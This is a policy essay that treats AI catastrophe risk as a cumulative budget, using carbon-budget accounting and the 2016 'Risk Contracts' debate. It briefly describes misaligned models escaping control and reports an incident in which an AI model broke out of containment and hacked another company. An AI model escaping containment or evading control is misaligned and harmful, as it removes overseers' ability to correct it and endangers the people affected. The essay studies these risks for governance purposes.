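# Carbon Budget Burden-Sharing as a Model for Dividing Cumulative AI Catastrophe Risk

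## What does it mean to set a budget for a harm that accumulates?

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a stated limit with a stated likelihood. Climate scientists estimate it in billions of tonnes. It works as a budget because a good part of every tonne stays in the air for centuries, so the eventual warming depends roughly on total emissions over time, and much less on their timing. Since the 1990s, governments have argued over how to divide the right to emit, or the effort of cutting emissions, among countries. This division is usually called burden-sharing.

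A few writers on AI have similarly proposed limiting the total probability that AI development causes a catastrophe over some period (a *risk budget*), then dividing that total over time or among the parties that create the risk. The most important of these parties are developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. The idea appeals because, with both carbon and AI, many parties add to a danger over many years, and everyone bears it regardless of who added what.

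### Limiting a rate and limiting a total

Soot falls or washes out of the air within days or weeks, so a city that wants clean air only needs to limit the rate at which its factories emit soot. If the factories keep to a daily limit, the air stays clean indefinitely.

The same kind of rule fails for carbon dioxide. If the world capped its emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year, it could emit 400 billion tonnes in ten years and 800 billion in twenty, and the planet would keep warming although nobody had broken the rule. If the world instead limited the total to 400 billion tonnes, it could emit 40 billion a year for ten years and then stop, or cut emissions in a straight line from 40 billion to zero over twenty years. Both paths use up the total. With a limit on the total, net emissions have to reach zero at some point, and every tonne one country emits early leaves less for everyone to emit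 later. A limit on the rate has neither consequence, which is why arguments about shares are much fiercer when the total is limited.

Safety regulators mostly limit rates. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of crashes doubles and the standard is still met. People can live with that because, after a crash, investigators are still alive to find the cause and engineers to fix the next aircraft. A low rate is much less comforting when a catastrophe can happen only once and nobody can undo it. Even a low rate makes such a catastrophe likely to happen eventually if it continues for long enough.

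### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe means that humans irreversibly lose control over AI or that AI causes mass death. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the first definition in an economic model of AI regulation. Gan is concerned with misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and become better at escaping control as they become more capable. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides a threshold for mass death, which is the death of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million people at today's population. Either kind of catastrophe can happen without the other. Humans could lose control of AI with few immediate deaths, and a terrorist group could use AI to start a pandemic while humans remained in control of the AI.

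Politicians and companies are often concerned with much smaller harms. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft of US legislation from the AI company Anthropic that sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Events of that size can happen many times, so a regulator would want to count them or add up the losses. A catastrophe in the stricter sense either happens in a given period or does not, so the quantity to limit is its probability.

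### Why probabilities do not add, and what does

If the world faces ten separate 1% risks of catastrophe, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The total risk is therefore about 9.6%, slightly less than the 10% you get by adding them, because each risk after the first matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

("Separate" is carrying some weight here. It means that the outcome of one risk tells you nothing about the outcome of another. If all ten depended on the same unknown fact, so that either all of them led to catastrophe or none did, the total would be just 1%.)

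This is awkward for anyone who wants a budget, since a budget needs a quantity that adds up. Statisticians who study survival times have one. The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Write it as λ. Now chop a period into many short steps, each of length Δt. A world that has reached the start of a step gets through it with probability 1 − λΔt, and to survive the whole period it must get through every step, so these probabilities multiply. As the steps become shorter, the product approaches e^(−H), where

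H = ∫ λ(t) dt

is the hazard added up over the period, or *cumulative hazard*. The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a total probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The cumulative hazard H for a total probability P is −ln(1 − P), so a 5% limit on the total probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.051.

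The correction is tiny at 5% but large at higher probabilities. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developers race at full speed and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. That number is the group's judgment, not a measurement, and Gan uses it as a scenario. A probability of 75% is a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. Half of that is 0.693, which is a probability of 50%. Two parties who split a 75% budget equally may therefore each impose a 50% risk, since the world then has a one-half chance of surviving each party and a one-quarter chance of surviving both. If they had split the percentage instead, at 37.5% each, their combined risk would have been only 61%.

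Cumulative hazard adds up across developers as well as across months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies whose individual hazards sum to the industry's hazard. In this model, a catastrophe that starts at any one company destroys what all three were competing for.

The table below converts some limits on total probability into cumulative hazard and shows how soon developers would reach them if each added a constant hazard of 0.01 a month.

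| Limit on total probability | Cumulative hazard (H) | Time to use it up, one developer | Time to use it up, three developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.010 | 1 month | 10 days |
| 5% | 0.051 | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 0.105 | 10½ months | 3½ months |
| 25% | 0.288 | 2 years 5 months | 9½ months |
| 75% | 1.386 | 11½ years | 3 years 10 months |

The monthly figure is close to a real proposal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives the example of a rule requiring companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Such a rule is a *ceiling*, which limits the hazard at each moment but not the total. If three companies each stayed just under the ceiling, their combined cumulative risk would pass 5% before the end of the second month, even though none of them had broken the rule.

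To stay within a fixed total forever, developers would have to bring the hazard down towards zero, much as countries have to bring down net emissions. They could still build AI, but building and running it would eventually have to add almost no further danger.

### Safety guarantees that contain a probability

Countries can estimate their carbon dioxide emissions from records of the fuel they burn, but no comparable record exists for the hazard of an AI model. One research programme, which its proponents named guaranteed safe AI in 2024, aims to prove a limit on the danger instead of measuring it. Its approaches share three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification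 if the world model is right.

For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how the system's switching decisions affect loads, lines and power stations. The specification might require that the probability of a blackout longer than a day stay below 1 in 10,000 over the next year. The verifier would have to show that no decision the system could make would break that bound. The proof is relative to the world model, so if the model leaves something out, such as a type of storm, the proof gives no protection against it.

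A catastrophe probability of exactly zero is probably an unachievable specification for a system that acts in the open world. The specification would then have to set a positive limit over a stated period, such as "less than 0.1% over ten years". Many systems can each meet this strict-sounding limit and still produce a high total risk. If a thousand systems have valid proofs that they meet it, each uses its full allowance, and their risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe over the ten years is about 63%.

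Holding the total risk to 5% would leave room for about 51 systems at 0.1% each, and somebody would have to decide whose systems those were. They could grant more allowances by making each one smaller, but it would then be harder to prove that a system stayed within its allowance. They would also have to decide whether to reserve some of the total for systems that nobody has built yet, because a developer who arrives in the eighth year may otherwise find nothing left. Better verification would not settle these questions, which climate negotiators also face when they decide who may emit how much carbon and when.

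### Who has treated AI risk as a budget

*Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI risk, proposed an early version of the idea. The post is subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World" and explicitly models its scheme on the market in carbon dioxide permits. Under the proposal, anyone could run an experiment that might destroy the world, provided that they held or could buy enough risk budget.

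The post sets out sample rules for a contract. The holder starts with a budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², a five-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world, and subtracts the probability that each action destroys it. The budget must never fall below zero. Before transferring part of the budget, the holder must also subtract the probability that the recipient will break the contract, and a breach counts as destroying the world. Anyone who creates a new intelligent agent must give it part of their own budget. In the discussion below the post, the author suggested starting with 10⁻¹⁵ for each human alive in 2016, or about seven in a million in total for roughly 7.4 billion people.

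The rule about new agents matters most for AI systems that build further AI systems. If each system passes half of its budget to its successor, even an endless chain of successors never uses more than the first system had. But each successor needs more safety work than the last. If one extra unit of work halves the risk from a new system, the second system needs one unit more than the first, the third needs two more than the first, and the total grows with the square of the number of systems. The author acknowledges that these are strong assumptions. Commenters also raised more basic objections, doubting that anyone could measure such probabilities and questioning whether a risk that the world has survived should still count against a budget.

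The phrase "risk budget" also appears in the 2025 framework by Campos and colleagues, which applies methods from aviation and nuclear power to AI. They start with a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and compare it to a budget that a developer may "spend" on different capabilities. A company focusing on coding, which brings a risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, might put more of its budget there and less into other capabilities. The company then turns each part of the budget into a pair of thresholds. In a hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, the company must reach a specified level of security to keep the risk of large economic damage below 1% per year. If it cannot, it must pause development.

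Campos and colleagues prefer to set a risk tolerance per unit of time, which is a budget in a weaker sense than a carbon budget because it renews each period. One of their examples allows a 10% chance per year that somebody uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that permits a 65% chance of at least one such event. They also define the tolerance for society as a whole, but in their illustration a single company uses it. If five companies each used the full tolerance, society would bear close to five times the risk it had agreed to, at least when the tolerance is small.

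*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a method for monitoring AI systems after release, splits a risk budget among the data, hardware and model of a single deployed system. The budget limits expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, and does not involve other developers.

No cumulative AI risk budget appears to be in force for the world, any country or any company. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no developer had explicitly set even a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers' safety frameworks had become fuller but "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", and cumulative risk can't be totalled without numbers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety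 controls and audits, but according to Gan it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists as unsolved both how to define acceptable risk in terms of actual harms and how to track risk that builds up across many developers.

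## How is the remaining carbon budget calculated, and how firm is it?

Climate scientists publish a new figure for the remaining carbon budget every year, whereas there is no agreed figure for the hazard of an AI model. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that, from the start of 2026, the world can emit 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) and still have an even chance of keeping global warming below 1.5°C. At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, it would emit that much in a little over three years.

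The physics behind a total carbon budget is solid, but the size of the remaining budget is much less certain, mostly because it is now a small difference between large quantities.

### Why the total matters and the date hardly does

Three papers in *Nature* established the idea in 2009. In *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, Matthews, Gillett and colleagues found that each tonne causes nearly the same warming regardless of when people emit it or how much CO2 is already in the air. In *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, Allen, Frame and colleagues estimated that a trillion tonnes of carbon (about 3.7 trillion tonnes of CO2) would most likely cause a peak warming of 2°C, and that people had already emitted about half of it. In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2°C*, Meinshausen and colleagues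 found a 25% chance of passing 2°C if the world emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050, and a 50% chance if it emitted 1,440 billion tonnes.

A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on global temperature whether it comes from a Polish power station or an Indonesian peat fire, because winds mix CO2 through the whole atmosphere within a year or two.

The year in which someone emits a tonne matters little because two opposing effects on surface temperature happen to be about the same size. Oceans and plants go on absorbing part of the tonne, so it traps less heat as the decades pass, which cools the surface. The oceans also absorb heat, which keeps the surface cooler than it would otherwise be, but they absorb less as the deep water warms, and this warms the surface. As a result, the tonne does most of its warming within about a decade, and the surface then stays roughly that much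 warmer for centuries.

A similar coincidence makes a late tonne of CO2 cause about as much warming as an early one. The heat that CO2 traps grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so each added part per million traps less than the one before. A rise from 378 to 478 parts per million, for example, traps about a quarter less extra heat than the rise from the pre-industrial 278 to 378. But oceans and land take up a smaller fraction of each tonne as emissions accumulate, so more of a late tonne stays in the air, and the two effects roughly cancel.

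The central estimate is that CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted. People have emitted roughly 2,800 billion tonnes since 1850, which comes to about 1.25°C. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025. On these figures, all other human influences on the climate added a net warming of about 0.1°C.

That "everything else" includes methane, which breaks down in about a decade, and sulphur particles from burning fuel, which reflect sunlight and are as short-lived as soot. Because neither lasts, scientists can't add them to a cumulative total and have to deduct their effect separately.

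### The formula, term by term

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used this formula in its 2021 report:

B = (T_limit − T_past − T_other − T_delayed) / TCRE − E

B is the remaining budget. The other terms, with the values that Forster and colleagues use for 1.5°C, are:

- T_limit is the warming limit, measured from the average temperature of 1850–1900.
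- T_past is the warming that people have already caused, 1.24°C on average over 2016–2025. A decade's average is steadier than any single year. The planet was 1.52°C above pre-industrial temperatures in 2024, with help from a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific), and 1.39°C above them in 2025, according to IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing on the same work for policymakers.
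- T_other is the further warming to expect from everything except CO2, about 0.10°C. It is positive even though the calculation assumes large cuts in methane, because sulphur pollution falls too and its cooling effect fades.
- T_delayed is the warming still to come after CO2 emissions reach zero. Its central estimate is zero, thanks to the balance between the ocean's uptake of heat and its uptake of CO2.
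- TCRE, the "transient climate response to cumulative emissions", is the warming per tonne: 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes.
- E is an allowance for feedbacks that the other terms miss, such as CO2 and methane from thawing permafrost. It is 7 billion tonnes.

The bracket comes to 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0 = 0.16°C. Dividing by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 356 billion tonnes, and subtracting the feedbacks leaves 349 billion.

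The 349 billion tonnes are counted from the start of 2021, because the warming figure is a ten-year average and so describes the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, which leaves 136 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The published figure is 130 billion.

(The gap is about the size that rounding would produce. The temperatures above are accurate to a hundredth of a degree, and a hundredth of a degree is worth 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of the world's emissions.)

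For an even chance of staying below 2°C, the budget is 1,050 billion tonnes, or 25 years of emissions at the current rate. That is 920 billion tonnes more than the published 1.5°C budget. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the extra half a degree should add about 1,110 billion. The shortfall implies that the deduction for other gases and particles is larger at 2°C, at nearly 0.2°C.

The budget can also run out at a different time from when warming reaches the limit, because some warming is delayed and the mix of other pollutants changes. At current emissions, the 1.5°C budget runs out early in 2029, while Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030.

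### How 500 billion tonnes became 130 billion

In 2021 the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2020. Six years later the budget was 370 billion tonnes smaller. Emissions accounted for about 250 billion tonnes of that fall, and changes in scientists' estimates accounted for the other 120 billion, nearly a third.

Most of the revision came from new estimates of how much sulphur particles cool the planet. Burning coal and oil produces these particles along with CO2, so a country that stops burning coal also loses their cooling effect. Newer models estimated a stronger cooling effect than the IPCC's had, which meant the world should expect more warming as the air got cleaner. Forster and colleagues attribute a loss of around 100 billion tonnes from the budget to this change, equivalent under the formula to less than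 a twentieth of a degree of warming.

A newer set of emission scenarios took off another 10 billion tonnes or so. Recent years had also been warmer than expected, and the higher estimate of past warming removed "a few tens" of billions more. (The rounded parts add up to slightly more than the whole.)

Revisions can also increase the budget. Mercator Ocean's *Key indicators of global climate change*, a summary of the previous year's update, gives the budget as 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. The world then emitted about 42 billion tonnes, but the budget from the start of 2026 was still 130 billion. A negotiator who saw only those two totals could have concluded that the year's record emissions had used none of it. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset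 the year's emissions. This was partly because a new version of one of the main temperature records slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

Scientists also revise their estimates of past emissions. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that estimates of past fossil emissions rose by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mainly because new research in 2026 found that old cement reabsorbs less CO2 from the air than scientists had thought. This revision is small compared with the uncertainty in total emissions. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026) puts CO2 emissions in 2025 at 42.8 billion tonnes, give or take 3.2 billion, and much of the uncertainty concerns forests and soils, for which there are no fuel records.

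Different research groups also get different budgets. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gave 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C. The previous year, the same group had given 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, the average of two estimates. One subtracted later emissions from the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes, which left 250 billion. The other subtracted a year's emissions from the newer figure of 130 billion for the start of 2025, which left 90 billion. A government could therefore have found respectable figures of 90, 170 and 250 billion tonnes for the same starting date and the same limit.

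### Choosing the likelihood

All these figures are for an even chance, and an even chance of failure is a lot to accept. Forster and colleagues also calculate budgets for other likelihoods. In billions of tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026, they include:

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
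| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

The differences between the rows come from a single term, the warming per tonne of CO2. A budget with a higher chance of meeting the target has to assume more warming per tonne. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Using 0.63°C instead of 0.45°C in the formula cuts the budget for 1.5°C from 136 billion tonnes to 34 billion, close to the published figure for an 83% chance.

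These percentages therefore describe scientists' uncertainty about a fixed property of the planet, the warming caused by each tonne emitted, rather than a chance event that recurs each year. If the true warming per tonne is low, the world could emit 130 billion tonnes and stay below 1.5°C. If it is high, the same emissions will take the world past that limit.

Scientists can work out how many tonnes go with each likelihood of staying within a temperature limit, but deciding which likelihood is good enough is a political choice. It depends on how bad it would be to exceed the limit, how much it would cost to emit less, and who would bear each loss. A low-lying island state and an oil exporter could agree on every number in the table and still choose different likelihoods. Governments have largely left the choice open. The 2015 Paris Agreement commits them to holding warming "well below 2°C"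 and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but attaches no probability to either goal.

The remaining carbon budget depends heavily on the chosen probability of staying within the temperature limit. For 2°C, raising that probability from 50% to 83% cuts the budget by 360 billion tonnes, more than eight years of current emissions. For 1.5°C, the budget for a 33% chance is 130 billion tonnes larger than the budget for a 67% chance, a difference as large as the whole budget for a 50% chance. Someone who sets a 5% limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe makes the same kind of choice more openly, because the probability is itself the budget rather than a condition attached to a number of tonnes.

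Delay also rules out some choices of probability. The Global Carbon Project projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that pace, the world used up the budget for a 90% chance of 1.5°C by the end of March and the budget for an 83% chance in September. Unless scientists revise the estimates again, about 37 billion tonnes will remain at the start of 2027 for a 67% chance, and about 87 billion for a 50% chance.

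### How much the percentages leave out

The likelihoods in the table cover only the uncertainty in warming per tonne. Every other term in the formula is uncertain too, and for 1.5°C several of these uncertainties are larger than the budget.

The budget assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Forster and colleagues find that the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how much countries cut emissions of gases other than CO2. If cattle farmers and gas companies fail to cut methane, the CO2 budget therefore shrinks, even if they emit no CO2.

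Uncertainty about past warming matters even more. The estimate of 1.24°C has a likely range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C, and a quarter of a degree corresponds to about 550 billion tonnes. At the top of the range, people had already used the whole 1.5°C budget. Much of the uncertainty is about how much of the warming people caused, because the measured warming over the same decade, 1.26°C, has a tighter range of 1.13°C to 1.36°C. The IPCC's central estimate of delayed warming was zero, with a margin of about 0.19°C either way, or roughly 420 billion tonnes.

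These ranges don't simply add up, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But when Forster and colleagues consider the wider uncertainties, the budgets for low temperature limits at high likelihoods of success become negative. A negative budget means the world has already emitted too much CO2 to stay within the limit at that likelihood, and could return below it only by removing CO2 from the air.

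The larger budgets are still useful despite these uncertainties. A swing of 200 billion tonnes is more than the entire budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, but less than a fifth of the equivalent budget for 2°C. The uncertainty in tonnes stays about the same as the budget shrinks, so the estimate is least reliable, relative to its size, when the budget is nearly used up.

### Dividing a total that moves

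Before governments could divide 130 billion tonnes among themselves, they would have to agree on how to count emissions, because countries and climate scientists treat forests differently. In their official inventories, many countries count all the CO2 that their managed forests absorb as a reduction in their emissions, including what the forests absorb only because there is more CO2 in the air. The scientists who calculate the budget treat that extra absorption as part of nature's response and have already allowed for it in their estimate of warming per tonne. Forster and colleagues put the resulting gap at about 8.9 billion tonnes a year, a fifth of global emissions.

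If countries measured their use of the 130 billion tonnes by their own inventories, they would count about 33 billion tonnes of emissions a year instead of 42 billion, and the budget would appear to last nearly four years. By then they would have emitted about 165 billion tonnes by the scientists' count, though every country could truthfully say it had kept within its share.

A different problem is that someone has to absorb revisions to the total. Suppose that in 2020 two countries had each received 5 billion tonnes of the 500 billion. By the end of 2025, the first has emitted 4 billion tonnes and the second, which closed its coal plants early, only 1 billion. Together they have 5 billion tonnes left. Scientists then revise the original total down by 120 billion tonnes, and the two countries' combined share of the reduction is 2.4 billion.

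The countries could each give up 1.2 billion tonnes, since they started with equal shares. The first country would then be 0.2 billion tonnes over its new limit, even though it had kept to the one everyone accepted at the time. Or they could each cut what they have left by the same percentage. The first country would then lose 0.48 billion tonnes and the second 1.92 billion, four times as much, because it had saved more. A country that foresaw this rule would have a reason to emit early, before a revision could reduce its allowance.

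Governments could hold back a reserve in case the budget is revised downward, but a reserve big enough to cover even the 200-billion-tonne swing from other gases would use up the whole 1.5°C budget. They could also define shares as percentages of the latest total, but they would still have to decide whether the percentages apply to the original total or to what is left. This would be much easier to settle before a revision than afterwards, when each country would know which rule favoured it.

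## Does catastrophe risk add up and run out as carbon does?

Carbon dioxide (CO2) is well suited to budgeting. Emissions add up, and the warming they cause lasts for centuries. A tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, and fuel records usually show who emitted it. People can also, in principle, remove CO2 from the air.

The probability of an AI catastrophe also adds up if you measure it as cumulative hazard, but it is much less like carbon in the other respects. A risk that the world has survived may leave nothing behind, and the risk one developer adds depends on what other developers are doing.

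### The dispute over risk contracts

LessWrong users debated much of this in 2016, in the comments on *Risk Contracts*, which proposed tradable rights to endanger the world. One critic pointed out that CO2 emissions are easy to measure and that each emitter is small enough to treat the price of a tonne as fixed. The critic doubted that risks to the world share these properties, especially when they come from conflict. Someone who threatens an opponent may not know whether the threat makes disaster more or less likely.

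The critic also asked why anyone would want a budget. Driving to the cinema instead of watching a film at home adds about one in ten million to your chance of dying, and the sensible rule is to go if the film is worth the added risk. A fixed risk allowance could only make you more or less cautious than that rule.

The risk allowance also seemed to refill. On Thursday, a drive planned for Friday is a risk. If you are home unharmed on Saturday, that risk has passed and you still have your whole life to risk.

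The proposer denied that the risk budget refills when a risky action causes no catastrophe. A risk contract counts the fraction of possible futures that an action destroys, and on that view the fraction still counts against the budget even if the actual future turns out fine.

The critic answered with the example of Russian roulette. One pull of a six-chambered revolver destroys, on average, a sixth of the player's future, but a player who survives still has all of it. If the budget starts at 1 and each pull uses 1/6, the player is allowed only six pulls in a lifetime. Seven pulls would use 7/6 of the budget, more than certain death would. But if the player spins the cylinder before each pull, the chance of dying within seven pulls is 1 − (5/6)^7, or about 72%. The amount used also depends on how the pulls are grouped, since all seven counted as one event would use only 0.72.

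The proposer already knew this, but thought the difference was negligible for the tiny probabilities in the contracts. The proposer also argued that holders would need only an upper bound on each risk, like those rocket engineers use to decide how many spare components to install. Another commenter was unconvinced and pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed even though its models had given a low upper bound on its risk.

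That left the question of why a budget is better than weighing costs and benefits each time. The proposer's answer was that many people would be doing the weighing. What if each of them thought a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the world reasonable, in return for a huge personal gain? (If just 1,000 people took that gamble separately, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%.)

### The arithmetic

The critic was right that repeated subtraction double-counts, and cumulative hazard fixes this. One pull of the trigger has a cumulative hazard of −ln(5/6), or 0.182. Seven pulls have a cumulative hazard of 1.276, which converts back to a 72% chance of death. The total is the same whether the player enters the seven pulls separately or as a single event with a 72% chance of death. A budget of 1, meaning certain death, becomes an infinite cumulative hazard, because no finite number of pulls makes death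 certain.

The proposer was right that the error from subtraction hardly matters at small probabilities, but it does matter at the much higher ones that people discuss in AI. For the sample contract's budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², subtraction and the exact method differ by about 10⁻²³. Subtraction also errs on the side of caution, because the chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the disasters are independent.

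### What lasts

CO2 from a car journey in 1990 is still warming the planet, but if a company trains a dangerous model and nothing goes wrong, the danger may leave no trace. Surviving a 4% risk of catastrophe doesn't leave the world 4% damaged. The cumulative risk exists only as a figure calculated by people planning ahead.

The model itself may remain and may still be dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk* comes from a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and stops accumulating once the event is over.

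Gan applies the distinction to frontier models. A developer adds *state hazard* each month it operates a model of a given capability. Each advance to a more capable model adds *step hazard*, which depends on the size of the advance, not how long it takes. If developers pause these advances, they add no more step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

A developer can also end a model's state hazard by switching the model off, as long as nobody else has a copy. But when a power company closes a coal plant, the carbon dioxide the plant has already emitted stays in the air and keeps warming the planet. In this respect, a model's hazard is more like soot, which falls out of the air soon after emissions stop.

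Some AI risks do accumulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that develops through many uses and decisions, with no single event to make it visible, and that may contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, officials might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody in the ministry could take them back. Dependence on AI, like the concentration of CO2, is a condition of the world that can build up. A limit on dependence might therefore resemble a carbon budget more than a limit on the probability of catastrophe does, although nobody has a unit for dependence that works as well as the tonne does for carbon.

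### Renewing the allowance after each survival

Suppose governments allow AI developers to impose a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and renew the allowance every January if no catastrophe has occurred. The cumulative risk reaches 9.6% after ten years, 50% after 69 years and 63% after a century. Whoever adopts the rule accepts that 63% risk at the start, even though at each renewal people can truthfully say that the earlier risks did no harm and that 1% is small. If the limit for the century had been 5%, the cumulative risk would exceed it in the sixth year.

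A budget therefore limits the risk of a plan, as judged when people make it. Surviving one stage does allow slightly more risk in the next. If the total is 5% and the first stage carries a 2% risk, the second stage can carry 3.06% instead of 3%, because the world faces the second stage only if it survives the first. Survival alone can add no more than this 0.06 of a percentage point without raising the original total.

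Engineers who program robots have had to choose between the two kinds of limit. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) covers both by capping the probability of a collision by time T at ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed total and δT grows with time. Designers who want to limit the risk of a whole task set δ to zero, which gives a limit like the carbon budget. If they care instead about the average rate of failure, they set ρ₀ to zero, and the allowance grows for as long as the robot runs.

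A planning program with a fixed limit on total risk must count the risks it has already taken, even those that turned out well. *Vulcan* (2018), a planning algorithm, tracks the combined chance of failure from a sequence of actions, even when every state along the way was safe. If it reset the count after each safe step, it could approve an endless series of small risks.

Unlike a robot's task, human history has no agreed end point, so it is unclear why people in 2076 should feel bound by a limit set in 2026. If a 1% risk was worth taking in 2026, and neither the danger nor the benefit has changed, it is worth taking in 2076 for the same reasons. The critic seems right on this point. A single decision-maker who counted every harm and benefit, including those to future people, would not need a budget.

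AI developers are not in that position. In Gan's model of three competing companies, each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Each also hopes to win customers by arriving first. As a result, a company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the companies decided together, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025, about 3% as much. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and could be far off, but they support the proposer's answer about many people weighing their own gains, since a shared limit is useful when those who take a risk don't bear all of it.

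### When evidence should change the budget

A Russian roulette player learns nothing about the risk by surviving, because the player already knows that the next pull has a one-in-six chance of being fatal. Nobody knows the equivalent chance of an AI catastrophe, so we might learn something about it from having survived.

How much we can learn about other models from surviving one depends on whether their risks share a cause. If ten models each carry an independent 1% risk, surviving the first is no evidence about the other nine. If either all ten are deadly or none is, surviving the first shows that the rest are safe, and developers could release them at no further risk. In that case, the critic is right that the budget refills.

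Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose experts think it equally likely that a technology carries a 5% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year. They would put the first year's risk at 2.55%. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should lower the probability of the more dangerous possibility from 50% to 38%, and their estimate for the next year to 1.9%. That is a modest fall for ten years of waiting. (Philosophers disagree about whether survival counts for even this much, since nobody would have been there to observe the alternative.)

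Survival is weaker evidence still if the technology keeps changing, because a weak model that never escapes may have been unable to. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, and the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20. The first 15 months account for a quarter of the cumulative hazard, equivalent to a 29% chance of catastrophe, and anyone who survives them faces a 65% chance in the last three. A company that refilled its budget after 15 months without a catastrophe would do so just before most of the danger.

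Other evidence can be much more informative than survival, and it can raise the estimated hazard instead of lowering it. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and hacked another company. The world easily survived that incident, but an assessor who had thought such escapes unlikely would have good reason to raise the estimated hazard of similar models.

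Evidence like this changes the estimate of how much of the budget an activity uses. It doesn't directly change the limit, which depends on how much risk people will accept. Climate scientists likewise keep the 1.5°C limit when they revise their estimate of how much carbon can be emitted before warming reaches it.

The AI Futures Project would also let the limit change. It suggests setting the limit for US companies at the level of risk the country could achieve by acting alone. The US government could tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. That may be good strategy, but it would permit more risk at home while the risk from abroad was growing.

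Planners can also decide in advance how they will respond to new evidence. Suppose a first model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Its successor carries a 1% risk if a new safety method works and 9% if it doesn't, with even odds. Training both regardless gives a total risk of 6.9%. If developers train the successor only when a reliable test shows that the method works, the total falls to about 2.5%, which fits within a 5% limit without anyone having to renew the budget.

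However, the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate each company's risk for an upcoming period, because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure.

### The first developer and the third

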